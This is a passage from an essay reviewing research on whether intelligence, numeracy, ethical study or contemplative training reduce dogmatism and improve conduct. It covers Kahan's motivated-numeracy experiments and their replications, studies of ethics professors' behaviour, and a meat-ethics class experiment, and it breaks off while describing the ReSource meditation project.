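The remaining participants saw the same numbers presented as results from a study of gun control. The rows now showed cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not, and the columns showed whether crime had gone up or down. The researchers again swapped the headings for a randomly chosen half of these participants, so liberals and conservatives each had an even chance of getting a table that supported the ban.

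Overall, participants got 59% of the answers wrong, which is worse than chance. In the skin cream versions, politics made no real difference and numeracy helped a lot. About 75% of the most numerate tenth answered those versions correctly, compared with only 57% for the gun control versions.

Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered seven. Among the less numerate, partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics than when it suited the other side. Among the more numerate, the gap was 45 points. Polarisation therefore rose with numeracy, as the gloomier view predicts, although the 20-point difference had a margin of error of 16 points either way.

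The model also estimated how much more likely the highly numerate were to get the right answer than less numerate people with the same politics:

| | Right answer suits their politics | Right answer does not suit their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points more likely | 11 points more likely |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points more likely | 3 points more likely |

Kahan found that more numerate partisans were no worse than less numerate ones at reading tables that contradicted their politics. The gap between the parties grew because numeracy helped people much more with tables that supported their politics. The journalist Ezra Klein's summary of the findings, "the smarter the person is, the dumber politics can make them", is therefore misleading.

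Kahan and colleagues attribute this to differences in when people bother to calculate. Suppose a numerate liberal sees that crime went up in 223 of the cities with a ban and down in only 75. The ban looks like a failure at first glance. She doesn't like this, so she works out the percentages and discovers, correctly, that the cities with a ban did better than the others. If the headings are swapped, the ban looks like a success, so she stops there and gets it wrong. A less numerate liberal may be just as unhappy with the first table but can't do the calculation that would support her view.

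### What happened when others repeated the experiment

In 2017 Kahan and Peters published a retest with 1,596 Americans, describing rumours of non-replication as "greatly exaggerated" in the paper's title. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) count the retest as a success but say that a replication by a different laboratory would have been more persuasive. They also list three successful tests by other teams, one of which tested 504 Australians on climate change.

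Connor and colleagues' own experiment, which appeared online in 2020 and in print in 2024, had 746 participants, most of them British. It replaced gun control with a stricter immigration policy that was supposed to reduce radicalisation. People's politics affected how well they read the table, as in the original experiment, but the effect was neither stronger nor weaker among the more numerate. The team had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money, so they could have missed a small difference. They also asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching the topic beforehand, which the original participants did not do.

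Other researchers disagree about how to count *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021). Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, list it among the studies that did not find the numeracy effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count its results as mixed. By their tally, one independent team had replicated the effect, six had failed to, and three had mixed results, but this leaves out two of the American studies that Connor and colleagues count as successes.

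Kahan and his colleagues had suggested that some replications failed because their samples were small or did not represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a panel that samples the whole American population, and one of the original authors agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. They tested 2,355 people in January 2022, about twice as many as Kahan had. Each person saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, with the same four numbers as before.

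People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, and numeracy helped about as much with welcome tables (an estimated benefit of 0.111) as with unwelcome ones (0.110). On gun control, the topic of the original study, less numerate people did about 19 points better when the answer suited them, while more numerate people did only about 2 points better, but this difference between the groups could easily be chance.

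Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) report the most recent of these experiments in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*. They asked 974 people in the United Kingdom whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that made their rules on Muslim prayer rooms more generous. They compared people who scored very high with people who scored very low on a questionnaire about respect for authority and tradition. The low scorers were right 73% of the time when support had fallen and 57% when it had risen. The high scorers were right 39% of the time when it had fallen and 55% when it had risen, although this second difference was not statistically significant. Numeracy did not increase the bias here either.

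In the British results, high scorers also did much better on the skin cream problem when the cream had reduced rashes (68%) than when it had made them worse (36%). People's political identities don't depend on skin cream, so something besides politics must have affected these answers, and it may have affected the answers about prayer rooms too.

Highly numerate people in the same experiment were right 89% of the time about the skin cream but only 68% of the time about prayer rooms. Less numerate people did poorly on both. Politics therefore seems to reduce good reasoners' advantage, and that part of Klein's remark may be true. But they were still more accurate than everyone else, and the drop in their accuracy did not depend on which answer suited them.

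The evidence for political bias is much stronger than the evidence that numeracy makes it worse, though the bias does not appear in every study. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine, and the two parties did about equally well on all of them. The largest study found a bias, but it was modest.

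Neither of the views that Kahan tested fits this evidence very well. Numerate people do not seem to use their skill mainly to defend their side, since they are more accurate even when the truth is unwelcome. But Stagnaro's result also means that the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome tables was about as wide among good reasoners as among poor ones. Most of these studies did not find the smaller gap among better reasoners that a hopeful reader would expect.

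These experiments also measure only part of what makes a belief dogmatic. They test whether people can interpret a table correctly, not whether the result changes their minds. A conservative could correctly report that the gun ban reduced crime in these cities and still oppose bans as much as before. He might be dogmatic, or he might reasonably think that one study proves little, or he might care about gun rights for reasons unrelated to crime. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

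### Loyalty or prior belief?

A person can misread a table in favour of her own side without caring what her side thinks. An accountant who finds that a corner shop apparently earned £40 million last month will check his sums, but he will not check them if the total is about what he expected. He checks the higher figure because he has good reason to think it is a mistake, not because he is loyal to the lower one.

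The same reasoning could explain why Kahan's numerate participants were more polarised. Suppose a numerate woman has read a lot about gun control and is 95% sure that any study of a handgun ban will find that it reduces crime. She looks at the table and it seems to show that crime went up. She knows that she reads such tables correctly 90% of the time, so there is a 10% chance that she has misread it. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining evidence with what one already believed, the probability that the study actually found a reduction in crime is

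(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

She should therefore answer that crime went down, despite how she reads the table. A less numerate woman who has hardly thought about gun control might be only 55% sure beforehand and read such tables correctly 60% of the time. For her, the same calculation gives a 0.45 probability that crime went down, so she should trust her reading of the table. If well-read conservatives are equally sure of the opposite, the numerate people will be more polarised, even though everybody in the example is trying to get the right answer.

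The numbers in the gun table are invented, but Kahan and colleagues found some evidence that people's expectations affect how they read it. People in the middle of the political range were 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban had increased crime. The researchers had not predicted this. They suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban to be ineffective. Such an expectation could affect someone's answer even if the result didn't threaten their identity.

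Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by asking people for their views on gun control before showing them the table. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched what they already believed. After allowing for this, they were still 8 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their political identity, down from 9. On these figures, prior belief explains only a small part of the bias. But a few survey answers can't capture everything a person has read and heard about gun control, so prior belief may also account for some of the remaining 8 points.

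The source of a prior belief is also hard to identify. One man is sure that gun bans work because he has read the research, and another because everyone he likes says so, but they would behave identically in the experiment. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that this problem affects research on politically motivated reasoning in general.

### Checking only the unwelcome answers

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre accept Kahan's account of the experiment for the sake of argument, but question whether it shows any motivated reasoning. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as unconsciously fitting one's assessment of the facts to some goal other than the truth. In politics, this means giving evidence less weight because it threatens one's group. A climate sceptic who dismisses a sound study without good reason would be an example.

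When the table seems to show an unwelcome result, Kahan's numerate liberal calculates exactly as she would for a skin cream, and she gets the right answer because her reasoning is sound. Her politics gave her a motive to reason but did not distort the reasoning, so Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that this is not motivated reasoning.

When the table seems at first glance to support her view, a numerate participant does not calculate. Here too, she isn't distorting her reasoning, because she barely does any. Some writers say that numerate people notice that the correct answer conflicts with their views and then stop using their skill. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre reply that she cannot notice this before calculating, because the numbers appear to support her view and only the calculation would show her otherwise.

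Kahan's explanation has a gap. Numerate people often do the calculation for the skin cream table, where nothing threatens their views, so the absence of a threat cannot fully explain why they skip it for a gun table that seems to support those views. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that people may hold back on political topics because they fear what they might find. That would be a motive for not looking, which is different from looking and then misjudging what one sees.

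The objection is a good one against Kahan's use of the numeracy effect as evidence for his theory, but it is less reassuring about dogmatism. Suppose a restaurant manager adds up a bill again only when a customer complains that it is too high. His rechecks are always correct, yet over a year the restaurant will keep a good deal of money that it should not have. Similarly, a person who checks only unwelcome evidence can end up with a firm set of false beliefs without ever making a bad inference. Greater skill would make those checks more accurate without leading the person to check welcome evidence too.

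Gustafsson and colleagues tested whether making the figures easier to check would reduce the bias. In their first experiment, they showed people the table again with a written explanation of how to work out the percentages. The bias shrank only slightly, perhaps because many people did not read the explanation carefully. In a second experiment, with 1,004 people, they printed the percentages in the table itself, and the bias became much smaller. Many of these people were evidently not determined to believe what suited them, since they accepted an unwelcome answer when they could see it without effort. They did not need to become more intelligent to do so.

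### Intelligence and religious belief

Research on religion seems to give the hopeful view more support. In 2013 the psychologist Miron Zuckerman and two colleagues combined 63 studies and found that more intelligent people tended to be less religious, with a correlation of about −0.24. In a larger analysis published in 2022, Florian Dürlinger and Jakob Pietschnig found a correlation of about −0.14. If intelligence and religiousness jointly follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would be the less religious one between 54% and 58% of the time.

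One explanation Zuckerman's team considered is that intelligent people are less inclined to conform, and so more willing to give up beliefs they grew up with. Another is that they tend to think analytically, and that analytic thinking weakens religious belief. If either is right, intelligence may sometimes help people let go of a belief that everyone around them holds.

But these studies measure what people believe about religion, not how dogmatically they believe it. A Catholic who has read the best arguments against her faith, changed her mind about hell and can say what would make her doubt the resurrection is not dogmatic. An atheist whose parents and friends are all atheists, and who has never spent an hour on the question, may be very dogmatic. If she scored lower than he did on an intelligence test, the pair would still add to the correlation between higher intelligence and weaker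 religious belief, even though he may be the more dogmatic of the two.

Testing whether intelligence makes people less conformist would require comparing places where religion is the norm with places where it is not. Independent thinkers may leave religion if most people around them are religious, but may adopt it in a secular society. Most of the studies come from the United States and other Western countries, so they are poor evidence about people in general. Differences in education might also account for part of the pattern.

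### Arguing for one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to look for, judge and produce arguments in ways that favour what one already thinks. David Perkins, a psychologist at Harvard, asked people to list the arguments on both sides of public questions. People with higher IQs thought of more arguments for their own side, but hardly any more for the other side.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West found a similar bias with a question about cars. They told one group of American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash. About 78% said that the United States should ban it. Another group read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and about 51% said that Germany should ban it. Prior belief may explain part of the gap, since many of the students had probably ridden in a Ford Explorer without harm.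 Even so, students with higher scores on a university entrance test showed just as much bias as the others.

This result is unusual because intelligence helps people avoid many other reasoning errors, such as ignoring how common a disease is when they interpret a medical test. A possible reason is that people rarely notice myside bias in themselves. A student who gets a probability problem wrong can learn the rule and do better next time, but one who thinks of five arguments for her own view has no sense of having made a mistake, because all five may be good.

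*Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) suggests a way round this. The study did not find that more numerate people were more biased when they answered Kahan's kind of problem in the usual way. But when participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the more numerate were more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. The study had only 55 participants, so the result needs repeating. If it is right, numerate people can recognise a good argument against their own view when shown one, but they do not look for one themselves.

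The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses the term "actively open-minded thinking" for the habit of searching for reasons why one might be wrong and giving them fair weight. A surgeon does this when she is confident of her diagnosis but asks a colleague to argue against it. Psychologists usually measure the habit by asking people how far they agree with statements such as that one should take account of evidence against one's own beliefs. People who score high also tend to do somewhat better on tests of cognitive ability, but many very able people score low.

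Baron also found that some students have a mistaken idea of what good thinking is. When he asked students to grade other people's arguments about abortion, many gave higher marks to one-sided arguments than to balanced ones, even when the one-sided arguments opposed their own position. They seemed to think that a good thinker argues for one side, as a barrister does. A teacher could correct this mistake without making the students more intelligent.

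It is not clear how well actively open-minded thinking protects people from bias on questions that divide political groups. In 2016 Kahan and Jonathan Corbin reported that Americans who scored higher on a measure of it were more divided by party over climate change. Baron disputed their conclusions. The questionnaire may be part of the problem, since dogmatic people can sincerely agree that everyone should consider evidence against their own beliefs while thinking mainly of their opponents. Kahan and colleagues allow that some disposition may protect people from political bias, but they think it is rare and distinct from numeracy and the other reasoning skills needed to understand science.

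## Do more intelligent people, or people who study ethics, behave better?

Someone can be dogmatic about gun control and still return a lost wallet, so research on belief does not settle how intelligent people behave. If intelligence by itself brings moral growth, people with higher intelligence test scores should cheat and steal less than others, and give more. Ethics professors should behave better than other professors if moral growth comes from careful thought about right and wrong. Researchers have found that more intelligent people behave somewhat better on average, but ethics professors behave much like their colleagues.

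### Are intelligent players kinder, or better at strategy?

Economists often study cooperation with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two students each decide, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns £3, and if both defect, each earns £1. If only one defects, the defector earns £5 and the other student earns nothing. Each student earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

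When two strangers play only once, cooperating costs money, so it is a reasonable sign of kindness or a sense of fairness. It is a much weaker sign when they play repeatedly. Suppose each player earns £3 in a round when both cooperate and £1 when both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns £5. One student cooperates until her partner defects, and then always defects. If there is a three in four chance of another round after each one, the game lasts four rounds on average. Her partner can expect £12 if he always cooperates and £8 (£5 + 3 × £1) if he always defects, so even a completely selfish partner will cooperate if he can work this out. If the chance of another round is only one in four, he can expect £4 from cooperating and about £5.33 from defecting, so he will defect.

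The economist Garett Jones combined the results of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at many American universities between 1959 and 2003. According to *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), he found that students cooperated 5–8% more for every extra 100 points in their college's average score on the SAT, a university entrance test that correlates well with intelligence. But Jones compared colleges rather than individual students, and colleges with high scores also tend to have richer students, who can better afford to lose a few dollars. Their students may also be more likely to know one another.

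Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) ran experiments that help explain why intelligent groups cooperate more. They divided people into high and low scorers on an intelligence test and had each group play separately. At first, the two groups cooperated about equally often. Cooperation then rose among the high scorers until nearly all of them were cooperating, while it declined among the low scorers. When the researchers made further rounds less likely, the difference disappeared.

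The high scorers seem to have been better at strategy. They returned a partner's cooperation more consistently, whereas lapses among the low scorers gradually led everyone to expect betrayal. Kindness does not explain these results well. If the high scorers had been kinder, they should have cooperated more from the start and kept cooperating when it became less profitable. The researchers also sorted people by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes warmth and trust. More agreeable groups cooperated more, but the difference did not last.

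Everyone in a cooperative group earns more, so good strategy benefits other people as well as the strategist, but only while the players expect to meet again. Kant's tradesman, who charges a child a fair price because it is good for business, would do very well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but he might cheat a tourist he will never see again.

### Generosity and crime

Several studies have linked intelligence to generosity. Guo and colleagues cite one in which people with better verbal ability were more likely to give to charity and gave more, even after the researcher controlled for income, wealth, education and personality. In other studies, more intelligent people were more generous in economic games and did more voluntary work.

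There are several possible reasons for this, and only the first has much to do with being a better person. Intelligent people may be better at noticing what someone needs and working out how to help. They may also see more clearly that a reputation for generosity brings friends, partners and promotions. Or generosity may be less of a sacrifice for them, because they tend to earn more and can more easily replace what they give away. A surgeon who gives £50 to a food bank sacrifices much less than a cleaner who does the same.

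Guo and colleagues gave 759 Chinese students 30 visual puzzles from a standard intelligence test and asked them to rate how well 21 statements about helping family, friends and strangers described them. The two scores had a correlation of 0.29, so intelligence accounted for about 8% of the variance in reported helping. If both traits followed a bell curve, the more intelligent of two random students would report more helping about 59% of the time. More intelligent students also described themselves as more empathetic, which statistically accounted for just over a quarter of the link between intelligence and reported helping.

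These students may not have helped as much as they said they did. The statements also included help that takes little sacrifice, such as listening to a friend's complaints. A student who listens patiently to his friends might never give up a weekend to help a stranger.

The evidence on crime is better, because courts keep records. In a large Danish study, the correlation between boys' intelligence scores and the number of juvenile offences on their records was about −0.19, and it barely changed when the researchers took social class into account. Intelligence therefore accounted for less than 4% of the variance in offending. The link does not seem to be explained by who gets caught, though clever offenders may be better at avoiding the police. The psychologists Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva asked teenagers in New Zealand about their own offences and found that offenders the police had never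 caught also had lower intelligence scores than teenagers who had not offended.

Thomas Frisell and two colleagues (2012) examined whether family background explained the link between intelligence and crime. They compared the test scores of about 700,000 Swedish men, mostly conscripts aged 18, with their convictions for violent crime. Men with higher scores were less likely to have a conviction (standardised coefficient −0.19). When the researchers compared full brothers, who share parents and usually a home, the coefficient fell to −0.10, so roughly half the link seems to come from things that brothers share. The other half might come from intelligence itself or from other differences between the brothers. For example, if one brother started taking drugs at fifteen, this could have both lowered his score and led him into crime.

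Most research of this kind counts offences such as theft and assault. A company director who hides a dangerous fault in a product may harm far more people than a burglar. Hiding it takes intelligence, and he will probably never appear in the figures.

### Intelligence and mindfulness

Guo and colleagues also asked their students about mindfulness, which their questionnaire treated as a habit of paying attention to the present. Intelligence and helping were less closely linked among the more mindful students. The researchers had expected a closer link, because they thought mindful students would be less absorbed in themselves.

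Each extra puzzle solved was associated with 0.67 more points of reported helping, on a scale from 21 to 105, among students one standard deviation below average in mindfulness, but with 0.29 fewer points among students one standard deviation above average. The researchers suggest that mindful people calmly accept the present moment, and so feel less of the distress or guilt that would drive them to help. They think this may affect intelligent people most, because intelligent people reach this calm more easily and helping would disturb it.

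The paper's title claims more than its figures support. More mindful students reported more helping overall, with a correlation of 0.38, which is higher than the correlation between intelligence and helping. The study's regression equation implies that, among students with average empathy, greater mindfulness went with less helping only for those who solved more than about 25 of the 30 puzzles. For those who solved 23, well above the average of 17, it went with slightly more helping. The published coefficients are rounded, so the true cut-off could be a couple of puzzles higher or lower.

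The evidence for the negative link is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a thousand times. But its test statistic, −2.20, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, or about once in 33 times.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The questionnaire mainly measured attention and left out much of what Buddhists mean by mindfulness. The students answered everything on one occasion, so the study can't show whether becoming more mindful would make a student help less. Mindful people may also be more honest about themselves. If so, they would report less helping than people who help equally often but exaggerate, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that mindful people help less.

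### Kohlberg's stages and how people act

Intelligence might improve conduct by helping people reason better about what is right. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral reasoning by asking people about dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that would save his dying wife and has to decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave and paid little attention to whether they thought Heinz should steal the drug.

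He described three levels of moral reasoning, each with two stages. At the lowest level, people think about punishment and advantage, so a child might say that Heinz should not steal because he would go to prison. At the middle level, they think about what others expect of them or what keeps society in order, so they might say that a good husband would steal the drug, or that nobody would be safe if everyone stole. At the highest level, they appeal to principles that could justify or condemn the laws themselves, so they might say that a life matters more than a chemist's property.

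Kohlberg held that cognitive development is necessary but not sufficient for moral development. A young child who can reason only about concrete things cannot consider what would happen to a whole society if its laws changed, so she cannot reach the higher levels. But people who can reason abstractly often don't apply that ability to moral questions. Kohlberg estimated that more than half of adults were capable of fully abstract thought, but that only about 10% of that group reasoned from moral principles.

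He also thought that mature moral reasoning is necessary but not sufficient for mature moral conduct. He cited an experiment in which students had a chance to cheat. About 70% of those at the lowest level of moral reasoning cheated, compared with 55% of those at the middle level and 15% of those who showed some principled reasoning.

Kohlberg's claim that moral development requires abstract reasoning follows partly from how he measured moral development. A farmer who has spent thirty years looking after a disabled neighbour, asked whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife, might say only that you don't let your wife die. Kohlberg would have given the farmer a low score for not stating a principle, but many people would think him morally mature. The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg's stages ranked abstract justice above caring for particular people. If moral growth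 includes becoming kinder, it probably requires less abstract reasoning than Kohlberg thought.

Later researchers have found a weaker relation between moral judgement and conduct than the cheating experiment suggests. *How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated?* (Ding, Shao and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which moral judgement explained only 10% of the variance in moral conduct. That is a correlation of about 0.32, so if two people were picked at random, the one with better moral judgement would also behave better about 60% of the time. The paper also describes a study in which 97% of people said they had the environment in mind, but only 2% then picked up litter lying near a bin.

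Ding and colleagues tested 264 Chinese students. Each student read two moral dilemmas and rated arguments for and against a proposed solution. After more questionnaires, the researchers told the students that the study was over and asked how much time, if any, they would give to another survey for no pay. The men offered 44 minutes on average and the women 45. Students who scored higher on moral judgement tended to offer more time, with correlations of 0.27 among men and 0.29 among women. This is a better measure than asking people how kind they are, although people may offer more time than they would actually give.

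The students had also described a good deed they remembered and said how it made them feel. Those who felt more moved and inspired offered more time, and among women these feelings predicted the offer slightly better than moral judgement did. When Ding and colleagues added the feelings to their statistical model, the share of variance it explained rose from 8% to 18%.

If intelligence improves conduct only by improving moral judgement, its effect on conduct must be small. For example, if intelligence correlates with moral judgement at 0.3, and moral judgement correlates with conduct at 0.3, then intelligence would correlate with conduct at 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) and account for less than 1% of its variance.

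### Do ethics professors practise what they teach?

Most people rarely think about morality in a sustained way, so perhaps moral reasoning affects how someone lives only after years of study. To test this, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust sent questionnaires to 980 professors in five American states for *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011). They received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They didn't measure intelligence, so the comparison tests the effect of studying ethics.

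The questionnaire covered eight issues: paying dues to an academic society, voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails, giving to charity and answering surveys honestly. The professors first rated how good or bad various actions were, then said what they did themselves. The researchers could check some of the answers because they had voting records and a membership list, and had sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students.

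The groups disagreed most about eating the meat of mammals:

| | Called eating meat bad | Ate meat at their last evening meal | Average meat meals per week | Ate no meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% | 4.1 | 27% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% | 4.6 | 20% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% | 5.3 | 13% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to say that eating meat was bad, but the groups did not differ significantly in whether they had eaten it at their last evening meal. The differences in the last two columns were significant, but Schwitzgebel and Rust had reason to trust the last-meal question more. Among professors who claimed to eat meat once a week, 21% had eaten it the evening before, when the figure should have been at most 14% if they were telling the truth.

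Professors outside philosophy were 8 percentage points more likely than ethicists to have eaten meat the evening before. This difference is not statistically significant, but it may still be real, and the true gap could be as large as about 18 points given the margin of error. Within each group, those who thought eating meat was bad were less likely to have eaten it. Of the ethicists who called eating meat bad, 27% had eaten it the evening before, compared with 52% of the other ethicists. The figures for professors outside philosophy were almost the same, at 23% and 51%. So ethicists who condemn meat seem to eat it about as often as professors outside philosophy who condemn it. Surprisingly, philosophers who were not ethicists condemned meat less often than the ethicists did but were the least likely to have eaten it.

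Socrates held that no one knowingly does wrong, so he would have to say that more than a quarter of the ethicists who condemned eating meat either did not really believe what they had just written or had stopped believing it when they ate meat at dinner.

On other issues, ethicists had similar or stricter opinions but behaved much like other professors. Only 9% of them thought that a typical professor need not give to charity, compared with about 25% of the other two groups. Yet they reported giving about the same share of their income as professors outside philosophy. The researchers also promised half the professors a $10 donation to charity if they returned the questionnaire. This promise made other philosophers more likely to reply but made no difference among ethicists.

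In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) combined 17 measures from this survey and their other studies. They had watched whether people slammed doors or left rubbish behind at philosophy conferences, and found that ethics books were about 1.5 times as likely to be missing from university libraries as other philosophy books. Ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of observations and other philosophers in 21.1%. The mix of measures is rather arbitrary and leaves out a great deal, such as how gently these people speak to their children. At the time, Schwitzgebel and Rust had also led all the published research of this kind.

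A team in German-speaking countries later repeated the survey with 417 professors and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. However, the ethicists condemned eating meat more strongly than other professors did and reported eating less of it. Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey in mainland China and also found little difference on most issues. Ethicists there reported 5.2 meat meals a week, compared with 6.6 among professors outside philosophy. They were also more likely to pay dues to an academic society, and gave more of their income to charity than other philosophers did.

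The Chinese results are less reliable, because only 8% of the professors replied. Ethicists were also about three times as likely to reply as the other professors, so the survey may have reached ordinary ethicists but unusually conscientious chemists, or the reverse. Almost none of the Chinese ethicists called eating meat bad, so they may have eaten less of it for reasons other than moral disapproval.

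### Why study might make no difference

Schwitzgebel and Rust set out four simple views of what philosophical reflection does and derived predictions about ethicists from each. They assumed that ethicists reflect more on moral questions than other professors do but are otherwise similar.

| View | Ethicists' conduct | Ethicists' opinions | Fit between their opinions and conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
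| Reflection makes people better | Better | Closer to the truth | Closer |
| Reflection changes nothing | The same | The same | The same |
| Reflection helps people find excuses | The same or worse | Perhaps further from the truth | Closer |
| Reflection reveals moral truths but does not motivate people | The same | Closer to the truth | Perhaps looser |

The evidence counts most clearly against the view that reflection makes people better, but none of the other three views fits all of it. The voting results suggest that ethicists find excuses. All the groups voted equally often. Ethicists who voted more also thought voting more important (a correlation of 0.36), but professors outside philosophy showed almost no such link (0.01). Perhaps an ethicist who rarely votes remembers that one vote almost never decides an election, and concludes that voting is not much of a duty.

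For charitable giving, by contrast, the correlation between how much professors thought people should give and how much they gave themselves was lower among ethicists (0.33) than among professors outside philosophy (0.62). This suggests that ethicists had reached more demanding conclusions without acting on them. Across all the issues, opinions and conduct were about equally weakly related in every group.

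Schwitzgebel and Rust leave open the possibility that reflection improves some conduct and worsens other conduct, so the effects cancel out. An ethicist who thinks hard about famine may give more money, but also find a clever argument for not serving on a committee. Another possibility is that people who become ethicists start out with weaker moral feelings than others, and reflection brings them up to average. Or ethicists may confine their reflection to work. One who spends her day defining harm may think no more than anyone else about whether to phone her mother.

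The professors in these surveys were all highly educated and had presumably thought about right and wrong at some point. If most of the benefit comes from considering a question seriously for the first time, comparing ethicists with other professors would miss it. A better test would be to teach an argument to people who may never have considered it and see what they do next.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

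*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. The researchers assigned some students to study the ethics of eating meat and the others, as a control group, to study the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic in a small group for 50 minutes. Singer is a philosopher well known for his arguments against eating meat.

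Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group (UC Riverside, 2020). The researchers also obtained records of what 495 of the students had bought at campus restaurants before and after the class, so they did not have to rely on what students said they ate. They looked especially at purchases of $4.99 or more, which were more likely to be full meals. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat, and stayed at 52% in the control group.

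This effect is about the size we would expect from the change in opinion. If the class persuaded an extra 14% of students, and they all stopped buying meat while nobody else changed, the share of meals containing meat would fall by about 7 points (14% of 52), which matches the observed drop. We can't tell from the records whether a few students gave up meat or many ate slightly less of it. The records also leave out food from elsewhere, so a student who skipped meat on campus might have eaten it at home.

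*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, tested the idea again. This time all 730 students in three classes read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched a video with footage from factory farms. The researchers had purchase records for only 113 of the students. Among these, meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, but it did not fall among students who had not taken the class. The effect may have been stronger in students who saw the video, but the numbers were too small to be sure.

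According to Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom*, the effect of the first class lasted for weeks, but the researchers disagreed about whether the argument or the video had produced it. If the argument changed what students ate, Hume could say that it only showed them how to act on a concern for animals they already had. If the video did, it may have worked by making them feel pity or disgust, which requires no skill in reasoning. Either way, the class changed what students bought without making them more intelligent.

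Moral growth has to last, but the researchers estimated that the effect of the first class persisted for only several weeks to a few months. A student who orders the bean burrito until the end of term and then goes back to beef has not grown much morally.

UC Riverside explains that the researchers chose meat partly because students' opinions about it change easily and their purchases are easy to count. A class on a subject people have firmer views about, such as abortion, might change nothing. Surveys of professors also give the most evidence that ethicists live differently when it comes to eating meat, though that evidence is self-reported. One reason may be that eating less meat requires little sacrifice. A vegetarian lunch costs about the same as a beef one, and having vegetarian friends can make it easier to keep going. The American ethicists who thought professors should give to charity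 typically suggested about 6% of income. Most people could find an argument against giving away $4,800 every year, which is what 6% comes to on a salary of $80,000.

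## Does contemplative training change conduct?

Students who took a class on the ethics of eating meat bought less of it for a few weeks or months. Contemplative traditions prescribe slower, repeated practice. A Buddhist who wants to become kinder might meditate for half an hour every morning, wishing other people well, starting with her sister and working up to a neighbour who annoys her. If some clever people are unkind because they lack this kind of practice, it should improve how they treat others without making them cleverer.

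The ReSource Project, led by the neuroscientist Tania Singer in Germany, is one of the largest attempts to test whether contemplative training changes conduct. It followed 332 adults and trained most of them for three to nine months. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018) reports the effects on participants' prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits others and involves some sacrifice by the actor.

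### Three courses and three kinds of kindness

The project taught attention, compassion and perspective-taking in separate courses so that the researchers could see which made a difference. Each course lasted 13 weeks, starting with a three-day retreat and continuing with a weekly two-hour class and about half an hour of daily practice at home.

In the attention module, participants focused on their breath, returned to it when their minds wandered, and noticed sensations in one part of the body after another. In the compassion module, they silently repeated wishes such as "May you be happy" for loved ones, themselves, strangers and finally people they found difficult. They also told a partner each day about one hard moment and one they were grateful for, while the partner listened without comment.

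The perspective-taking module taught people to watch their thoughts come and go without taking them for facts. It also included a guessing game, which *Know Thy Selves* (Böckler, Herrmann and colleagues, 2017) describes. Each person named six "inner parts" of their personality, then described a recent event as one of those parts would see it, and a partner guessed which part it was. For example, a man might describe his job interview as his inner clown would see it.

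One group of 80 people took the attention, compassion and perspective-taking modules in that order. A second group of 81 took attention first, then perspective-taking, then compassion. A third group of 81 took only the compassion module, and 90 people had no training but did all the same tests. The researchers matched the groups for age, income, IQ and personality, so differences in intelligence should not explain differences in the results.

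The team measured prosocial behaviour before the training and again towards the end of each module. The measures fell into three groups, or factors, which barely correlated with one another:

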